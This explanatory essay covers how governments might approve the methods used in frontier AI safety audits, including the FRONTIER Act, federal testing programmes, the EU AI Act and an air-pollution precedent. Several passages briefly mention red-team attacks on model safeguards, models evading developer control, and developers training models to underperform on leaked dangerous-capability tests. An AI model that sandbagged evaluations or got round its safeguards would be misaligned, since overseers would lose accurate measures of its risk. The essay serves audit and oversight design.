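# Government approval of the methods used in frontier AI safety audits

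## What governments would be approving

In a frontier AI safety audit, an outside organisation examines how dangerous a developer's most capable AI models are and how well the developer controls that danger. Such examinations already happen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes them as mostly arranged through one-off private contracts, with the developer having a large say over timing, scope and publication. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal and external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026), but several bills would make audits compulsory. Once a law relies on an auditor's judgement, someone has to decide which methods of reaching that judgement are good enough,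 and the dispute is over whether the government should do so.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, supplies workable definitions of the main terms. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced it on 23 July 2026 as a bipartisan measure whose sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is not law and may change. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that Trahan is reworking the bill and that Obernolte, a California Republican, has not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November, but no new bill text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). For now, the July text is the version to use.

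### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Under the bill, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later training that modifies it. Biometric Update reports that another federal bill uses the same threshold. Computing power is easy to count but only indirectly measures what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier systems by ability, as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, those models would fall outside the bill's definition, and the official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

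Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, so an auditor assessing biological risk has to compare what the model provides with what people can find in a library or through a search engine.

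The bill sets no numerical limit on this risk. It calls for enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The same small chance of disaster might therefore be acceptable in a model that speeds up medical research but unacceptable in one that has little benefit.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

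The bill would require large developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework, a set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. An outsider could ask two different questions about the framework.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards, if followed, keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Suppose a company promises in its framework to put 200 biology questions to every new model and hold back any model that gets more than 80% of them right. If its records show that it asked the questions and released the model after it scored 74%, the company has complied. An adequacy assessment would examine whether a model that scores 74% could help somebody make a weapon, and whether 80% was a sensible threshold. Brundage and colleagues draw a related distinction between verification,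 which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or a company.

The FRONTIER Act would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments, depending on the developer's size. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need a compliance audit every year. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess adequacy continuously and report at least every six months. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not comply by writing an empty framework and following it. A compliance auditor would still have a text to check against, whereas an adequacy assessor has to find out how dangerous the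 model is. Most of the argument about approving methods concerns the assessor's task.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation method is a procedure for finding out how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work, including the rule for interpreting the result. In a simplified example with invented figures, an auditor wants to know whether a new model would substantially help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen.

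The auditor starts with a question set. Biologists work out where an amateur would get stuck and write questions about those steps, typically about practical laboratory procedure. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this a bottleneck assessment. The auditor must choose which steps to cover and how hard to make the questions. Even a harmless model does well on questions that are too easy, so a high score doesn't indicate danger. If the questions are too hard, a model can fail them and still be useful to an amateur. The questions may also test the wrong thing, since a model can know a great deal about pathogens from textbooks without being able to rescue a failed experiment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors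 want them to.

The auditor must also choose exactly what to test. The version of the model that the public will use may refuse to answer, in which case the auditor learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model knows. A version with limited safety training avoids this problem, if the developer will provide one. The score can also shift with small changes in the wording of a question, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and the number of attempts the auditor allows.

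Next, specialists spend days in open conversation with the model, looking for help that a fixed list of questions would miss, such as planning a long procedure or diagnosing why a step failed. Some of them attack the safeguards, for instance by writing a chemical compound in an unusual notation. The auditor chooses the experts, the hours they get, what they know about the safeguards beforehand, and whether to write down in advance what would count as an alarming finding. Two competent teams could report different findings on the same model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams can miss a new line of attack.

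The third step is a trial with human participants. The auditor randomly divides volunteers into two groups and gives both a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. If the group with the model does better, the model probably made the difference. The auditor must decide who the volunteers are (complete novices or biology students, for example), how long they get, whether anyone teaches them to use the model well, and which harmless task is close enough to the real one. The number of volunteers matters just as much, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

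The auditor then needs a threshold, and reasonable auditors can reach opposite decisions from the same data. Suppose 6 of the 60 volunteers with only the internet finish the task, compared with 12 of the 60 with the model. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points below zero to about 23 points above it. An auditor who restricts a model only if the trial shows a statistically significant improvement would pass this one, because the interval includes zero. An auditor who clears a model only if the trial rules out an improvement of 15 points or more would fail it, because the interval extends past 15. The two rules place the burden of proof on different sides, and further study of the same 120 volunteers can't settle which rule is right.

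Last, the auditor has to reach a verdict, which may mean weighing together a worrying score on the question set, a split among the experts and an inconclusive trial. The auditor also has to judge how far the safeguards on the public version reduce the danger and, under the bill's definition of acceptable, whether the benefits outweigh the remaining danger. The Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers against "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", an error the auditor would make by reading the inconclusive trial as proof that the model gives no help.

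### Four things a government can approve

"Government approval" could attach to the auditor, to the auditor's plan, to a particular method, or to the verdict on a model.

Approving the auditor means vetting the organisation's staff, security and independence from the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme of this kind, with tiers and specialties. Vetting the auditor settles very few of the choices just described. A laboratory with first-rate biologists and no financial ties to developers can still write questions that are too hard, or recruit 20 volunteers when it needs 500.

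Approving the plan means accepting the methods an auditor proposes to use, and the FRONTIER Act would make this approval a condition of the licence. A plan that promises "a controlled trial with participants who lack laboratory training" does not specify the trial's size and is compatible with both of the threshold rules above, so an official could approve it without approving either rule. Supporters see this looseness as an advantage. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for not writing a single testing method into statute.

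When a government approves a particular method, it declares that asking a specific version of a model a specific set of questions, and judging the answers against a specific threshold, is a valid way to measure a specific risk, or perhaps the only valid way. The approval doesn't cover the competence of whoever runs the test, or the test's use for other risks. A good test of whether a model helps with pathogens doesn't show whether it can break into a power grid. The bill itself prescribes no such test, but it leaves room for official ones. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods that bear on a model, the Secretary must apply them before finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

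The remaining option is for the government to approve the auditor's verdict or replace it with its own. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes close to the latter. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. The NSA could therefore clear a model without approving any outside auditor or auditor's method. Current federal policy is more cautious, since Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for voluntary access and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

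The FRONTIER Act would also let the government act on a single model, but only to suspend or restrict it. The Secretary of Commerce could do this if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Because the Secretary makes the finding, a model could be taken off the market even if a licensed verifier with an approved plan had given it a clean report. An order would not show that the verifier's methods were bad, since the developer might have removed a safeguard after the assessment.

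### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when an audit clears a model whose risk is unacceptable, and a false fail occurs when it rejects or restricts a model whose risk is acceptable. A false pass can lead to the kind of incident the bill defines. A false fail keeps the model from people who would have benefited from it and wastes the developer's time and money without improving safety.

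Any method that involves chance will produce some of both kinds of error. Imagine that an auditor reduces the whole biological evaluation to a danger score, and that models with acceptable risk score 40 on average while models with unacceptable risk score 60. Chance differences in the questions, testers and volunteers spread individual scores around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The auditor fails any model that scores above a set threshold.

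| Scatter of scores (standard deviation) | Threshold | False passes, as a share of unacceptable models | False fails, as a share of acceptable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 45 | 7% | 31% |
| 10 points | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 points | 55 | 31% | 7% |
| 5 points | 50 | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 45 turns every score between those numbers from a pass into a fail. Some of the models in that range are dangerous and others are harmless, so false passes drop by more than half and false fails nearly double. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Unless the method changes, moving the threshold can't reduce both errors, so where to set it depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which is a judgement about values as much as about biology.

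A better method can lower both error rates. If the auditor halves the scatter by recruiting more volunteers, asking more questions or using several teams of experts, both fall to about 2% at a threshold of 50. Better questions can also help by widening the gap between the scores of dangerous and harmless models.

Some flaws in an audit have the same effect as an unintended change in the threshold. If the auditor tests a version of the model that refuses many questions, or does too little to draw out what the model can do, every score might come out 5 points too low. This would lead to the same errors as raising the threshold by 5 points. A government that approved a threshold of 50 but left the rest of the procedure open would therefore have fixed much less than it seemed to.

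The percentages also depend on how many of the audited models are acceptable. If only one model in 20 is unacceptable, then with the 10-point scatter and a threshold of 50, nearly four in five of the models that fail will be acceptable. Developers would rightly complain that most rejections were mistakes, even though the method is just as likely to pass an unacceptable model as to fail an acceptable one.

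There are three main positions on who should make these choices. Some people would have the government set the methods itself, or at least specify reference methods against which auditors must compare their own. Others would have each auditor propose its methods, which the government would accept or refuse as a condition of the auditor's licence. A third group would leave methods to the auditors' professional judgement, without government approval.

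## Government sets the methods or runs the tests

A government can control audit methods by writing them and requiring auditors to use them, or by testing the models itself. Either way, the government decides on the questions, volunteers and thresholds. Written methods have to be clear enough for outsiders to follow, while an agency that tests models needs its own biologists, hackers and computers.

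### The case for public control

The developer collects the revenue from a dangerous model, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill or injure have no contract with the developer or its auditor. No company could compensate the victims of a large enough pandemic. As in the invented biology trial, a model can pass or fail on the same data depending on whether the auditor demands proof of danger or proof of safety. That choice determines how much risk the public bears, which is a reason for officials who answer to voters to make it.

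Some tests also require knowledge that few private auditors can lawfully have. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon reveals anything important, an assessor has to know which details governments keep secret. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note that some people in private industry hold security clearances, but companies would struggle to develop evaluations from classified material on a large scale and couldn't use the most sensitive material at all. They also warn against applying this argument too broadly, because much of the work on biological risk tests whether a model can guide someone through a laboratory method or work out why an experiment failed, and the people who write those questions don't need a clearance. Secrecy is therefore a much better reason for government to control nuclear tests than to control a whole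 evaluation.

A common method would also make audits comparable. If one auditor runs a trial with 120 volunteers and another relies on five experts, nobody can tell from the two reports which model is more dangerous. If both used the same method, an official could rank the models, follow the trend from year to year and notice when one auditor's results are out of line. But every audit would also share the method's gaps, such as a route to a weapon that the official questions don't cover. A government could limit that danger by treating its method as a minimum and letting auditors add their own tests.

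Government testing is more practical for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a proposed framework that relies on private assessors, points out that with about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

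### Proposals for compulsory testing

The most direct proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would require the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on request. The department would offer "standardized and classified testing", including attacks by teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. Anyone who deployed a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

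The bill sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release its model without breaking this law. The tests would mainly supply evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing, and then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless renewed. An advantage of testing first is that officials would see how a range of models scored before anyone had to decide which scores were unacceptable. The drawback is that, in the meantime, a model could reach the public even after a government report had documented that it was dangerous.

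Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat in the House, wants advance government review of AI to be mandatory, and wants the government to act on what it finds. When President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in June, Gottheimer (2026) wrote of advance review in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*: "While this process can't be bureaucratic, it shouldn't be optional." He repeated the call on 17 November, a week after introducing the American AI Security Act. Under the bill, the NSA would check AI for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, he thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review.

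If the NSA missed the bill's deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it also means that a shortage of testers could let a model through unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology identifies the same weakness in the framework it examined, which would also set a deadline for a mandatory federal evaluation. It says the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's ability to keep up with new releases, given its staff and tools.

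According to Encode, an advocacy group, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested on television before the June order that developers might release future models only after they had been proven safe, as with drugs that need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The order rejected any such requirement. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and Gottheimer's to two House committees. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

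### Which tests belong in public hands

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, gives qualified support for public control. It compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and company accounts. It divides each audit into three stages (developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it) and records who carried out each one. Governments tended to do more where the possible harm was severe or poorly understood, where checking was expensive, where the evidence was sensitive and where a few firms dominated the market. Nuclear plants and aircraft meet these conditions. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for an agency to test every one, and the harm they can do is relatively small, so private parties do most of the auditing.

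The researchers used these cases to develop a procedure for assigning an audit. A policymaker first assesses how critical the audit is, then who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and chooses the type of auditor on that basis. For advanced AI, they recommend direct government involvement in tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, involve sensitive information and need deeper access to the model than an ordinary user has. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's management and security and run standard question sets that anyone can run from outside.

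The researchers' conclusions are less favourable to a government monopoly on methods. In the nuclear cybersecurity case, public bodies judge the evidence, but private parties also help develop the audit, and the researchers expect every type of auditor to help develop AI audits. They acknowledge that they observed how industries divide the work without measuring which divisions prevent more accidents, and that they assumed an arrangement works well when it fits its industry's conditions. Their comparison of nine industries can therefore show that government testing is a normal response to certain risks, but not that it is the best one.

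Thurnherr and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the narrower job of writing the tests. A government institute could write them alone, hire experts to write them jointly, give grants to independent groups or leave the work to AI companies. They would first identify which of these could develop a given test, then choose the most suitable. An institute working alone offers the most secrecy and independence, but it needs a lot of money and does little to build expertise outside government. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, speed matters more than the usual considerations, so whoever can write one fastest should do it.

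They also describe a practical obstacle to having different people write and run the tests. Interpreting a score can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, and some techniques for drawing out a model's abilities have to be adjusted for each model. An agency that published only a question set would leave auditors without much of the information they need. Working jointly with contractors avoids some of this problem but requires more coordination.

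### What governments can do now

The main civilian testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding them to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. However, the agreements have no basis in statute. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* says that companies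 can withdraw at any time and that the centre can't delay or block a release.

Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second channel, which covers only hacking. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the programme in August. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI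 models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

Here the US government sets a method with a threshold. An outside auditor without a clearance can't compare results against it unless officials choose to share the assessments, so the method does little to make private audits comparable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps: major developers might decline to participate, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find problems.

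Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers and also relies on cooperation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's attack team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the companies so that they can fix the problems. Developers appear to use its work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since developers choose what to publish and some of CAISI's work is secret.

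The European Union has the strongest power now in force. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying with the Act, or when the Commission is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model and demand access to it, including its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards. The Commission can also restrict a model or have the company withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, and Article 92 prescribes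 no particular test.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Must developers take part? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Operating | No | No |
| US programme for testing hacking ability | Finalised in August | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force since 2 August | Yes, if the Commission demands access | Not under Article 92 itself, but Article 93 allows restriction or withdrawal |
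| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in the Senate | Yes | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in the House | Yes | Generally, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |

### A precedent from air-pollution law

None of these arrangements gives outside auditors a public method to check their own against. American air-pollution law provides one for measuring instruments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets legal limits on pollutants, and state and local agencies measure the air to see whether their areas meet them. The rules for accepting a measuring method are in Part 53 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR Part 53). The procedure for fine particles, those up to about 2.5 micrometres across, is a good example.

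The EPA begins by specifying a reference method in detail. A pump draws air through an inlet that removes larger particles and then through a filter, at 16.67 litres a minute for 24 hours, or 24 cubic metres in total. A technician weighs the filter before and after, at a controlled temperature and humidity, and divides the weight gained by the volume of air. A gain of 240 micrograms means a concentration of 10 micrograms per cubic metre.

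Weighing filters is slow, so a manufacturer may prefer to sell an instrument that gives hourly readings by shining light through the air. To have it designated as an equivalent method, the manufacturer runs it beside reference samplers in several parts of the country, because particles vary by place and an instrument that works in dry mountain air may fail in a humid city. An analyst then plots the instrument's readings against the reference readings and fits a straight line. With perfect agreement, the line would have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. For an instrument of this kind, the EPA requires a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 and limits how far the line can miss zero and how widely the points can scatter around it. If the instrument meets the requirements, agencies may use it in place of the filter, though the EPA can later cancel the designation.

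The side-by-side trial doesn't catch every error. In 2016 the EPA designated an optical monitor, the Teledyne T640, as equivalent, but in everyday use it tended to read higher than the reference filters. The agency approved a correction in 2023. Officials could detect and measure the error because other stations were still weighing filters.

This system separates decisions that AI proposals often combine. The legal limit sets how much pollution is acceptable, the reference method defines how to measure it, and the equivalence test determines which other instruments are allowed. Manufacturers can therefore invent better instruments, and the EPA can tighten the limit, without either change requiring the other.

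### What an AI counterpart would need

An AI regulator would first need a stable quantity to measure. An air pollution reading of ten micrograms per cubic metre means the same thing in Denver in 2005 as in Boston in 2026. But how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen depends on who the amateur is, which tools are at hand and what is already on the internet, so the result can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model raises the success rate in a trial from 10% to 25% this year. If better public information raises the success rate without the model to 20% two years later, the same model may add only 5 percentage points. Someone comparing the two results would think the danger had fallen, although amateurs with the model were as capable as before.

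The particle rule suggests a way around part of this problem. Airborne particles vary in size and some evaporate from the filter, so the EPA doesn't claim that its method captures a true value. Its rule defines accuracy as agreement with the reference method, so the procedure defines the quantity. An AI agency could do the same with, for example, the share of 200 secret hacking tasks that a model without safeguards completes with specified tools, ten attempts per task and $1,000 of computing per attempt. Two competent teams that followed this procedure should get similar numbers.

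Such a number would be stable, but its meaning would be less certain than that of a particle reading. Large health studies link particle concentrations to illness and death. No comparable evidence links scores on hacking tasks to damage to hospitals or power grids, so experts would have to establish that link through experiments and judgement. A government could therefore settle on a scale well before it could defend a pass mark. Developers also have a reason to lower their scores, and if the tasks leaked, a company could train its model to fail them without reducing its wider hacking ability. The agency would have to keep the tasks secret, replace them, and check that each new set was as hard as the old one, which it could do by running both sets on saved copies of older models.

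Equivalence testing would be easier for AI than for air in one respect, because an agency can give two teams identical copies of a model. The difficulty would be finding enough different models. Suppose four models complete 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks under the reference method, and 12%, 21%, 43% and 66% under an auditor's cheaper method. The fitted line has a slope of 1.09, just inside the EPA's range. A fifth model works best over long sessions, which the cheaper method cuts short, so it scores 60% on the reference method but only 30% on the cheaper one. Including it lowers the slope to 0.71. The EPA guards against this problem by testing in different climates. An AI agency would need models from several developers, trained in different ways, and would have to repeat the comparison as new kinds of model appeared.

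A reference method would suit the automated parts of an evaluation, such as question sets and hacking tasks, much better than open-ended sessions with experts or the final judgement about whether benefits outweigh risks. An official could use it to detect that an auditor's test was giving unusually low scores, but not to determine whether the model was safe to release.

### Staff, access and political independence

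Critics object that governments aren't equipped to do any of this. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by including a share of a federal technology loan. It estimates that a limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and create baseline standards, would need $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, less than the limited version would need. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient but withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on hiring technical experts.

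Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the US spends on CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer gives the ratio as almost one to six. These ratios are fairly consistent if Transformer counted the loan, since both then imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people.

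Even the British institute may be too small for compulsory audits. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people collecting evidence on a single threat. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. They scaled staffing levels in other regulated industries to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue, but the amount of testing depends more on how many models developers release and how many dangers each one might pose.

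Lack of money is the easiest part of the objection to answer. A fully equipped CAISI would cost about $250 million over three years, or 2.5% of the $10 billion a developer would have to spend in that time to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Congress could pay for it directly or charge developers a fee. Skilled staff are harder to get, because AI companies compete for them and hiring caps apply whatever the budget. But writing a reference method would take fewer of them than testing every model, since outside auditors would do the routine work.

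Under the voluntary system, CAISI already receives models without safeguards, but only while companies find cooperation worthwhile. A law could fix this weakness by requiring companies to provide models and records. That requirement would also increase the damage from a security breach, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce that risk, though the agency would then have to rely on the developer's equipment.

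Political independence is the most serious difficulty, as CAISI's recent history shows. In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Next Web attributes the removal to his earlier job at Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration. His successor resigned within months. The centre has since stopped publishing its research, and its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and other defenders of closer ties think such ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. Even so, a company out of favour with the president would have reason to doubt a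 verdict against it, and the public would have reason to doubt a good result for a company he liked.

One response is to divide the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on AI companies for income. A second group of experts would then review the evidence, though agencies would still make the final decision. Those experts would work under contract to the Defense Department, which also oversees the NSA, so they would be more independent of industry than of the government.

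If an agency publishes its method and threshold, outsiders can see when an official departs from them to favour a company, and a rejected developer can ask another team to repeat the test. Some tasks must stay secret to remain useful, but the agency could usually publish the number of attempts, the computing budget, the scoring rule and the threshold. When an agency keeps all of these secret, as the United States now does for its hacking tests, outsiders have to trust both its competence and its motives.

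## Government approves each auditor's own plan

A government can decide what safety tests must achieve and let private auditors work out how. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheap and effective ways of meeting the government's goals. Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public.

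Self-driving cars are an easy case. Suppose a government will tolerate one serious crash per 10 million miles. One private regulator might make manufacturers run simulations, while another might inspect software or study near misses. Officials don't have to know which approach is best. At the tolerated rate, a billion miles would produce about 100 crashes, so officials could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose cars had 180.

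AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge a verifier by its results. Suppose a verifier wrongly clears ten models, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 60% chance that no catastrophe happens that year, and officials would see no sign of the mistakes. They therefore have to judge the verifier's methods in advance, as they do when they approve its plan. Plan approval keeps the competition between methods, but it requires some of the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark thought governments lacked.

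### From application to licence

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a version of this scheme into federal law. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan listing the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The plan would also have to name any subcontractors and explain how the applicant would recommend corrective action, assess whether the developer had carried it out, and keep its own methods up to date. The applicant would have to show that its staff and any subcontractors were technically qualified for the work.

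Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences, but the Under Secretary would make the decision. A panel on biological weapons could advise, for example, on whether a trial with 60 volunteers in each group was large enough to detect a worrying effect.

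The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for assessments, after public comment and within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill specifies little about their content, so they could be very general or quite specific. Requiring verifiers to use "scientifically sound methods" would leave almost everything to the verifiers' plans, while requiring every biological assessment to include a trial with at least 500 volunteers would come close to the government setting the method itself. How much the bill differs from direct government control would therefore depend heavily on these requirements.

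Once licensed, a verifier could demand unredacted records and access to the developer's staff and systems. Its report would have to describe any important restrictions the developer placed on that access. The verifier would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to suppress an unwelcome finding, although the bill would not prohibit the verifier and developer from discussing drafts. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether it thought that was enough.

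If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

The bill gives the government few tools to use between a bad report and an emergency order. A developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, or respond to and publish its reports. But the bill lists no fine for a developer that responds on time and rejects the verifier's advice. Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants Congress to fill this gap so that the government can push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

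### Losing the licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence on any of several findings. Some concern the verifier's conduct, such as submitting a misleading plan, departing from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or losing its independence from the industry. Two others bear directly on its methods, namely that changes in technology have made them obsolete, or that models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

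A model could fail in this sense without hurting anyone. Suppose a verifier clears a model in March, and in June government testers find a simple trick that makes it give detailed help with a nerve agent. If the Under Secretary concluded that the model's risk outweighed its benefits, the verifier could lose its licence before anyone had used the trick. This is much better than waiting for disasters, provided that somebody looks for such failures.

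The verifier could keep its licence only if it had identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate corrective action, and the developer's failure to act was to blame.

The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But these checks are optional, and the bill doesn't require a different verifier to carry them out, so officials could have a verifier repeat its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were, but it would not have to report how often they were wrong.

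### Changes since the June draft

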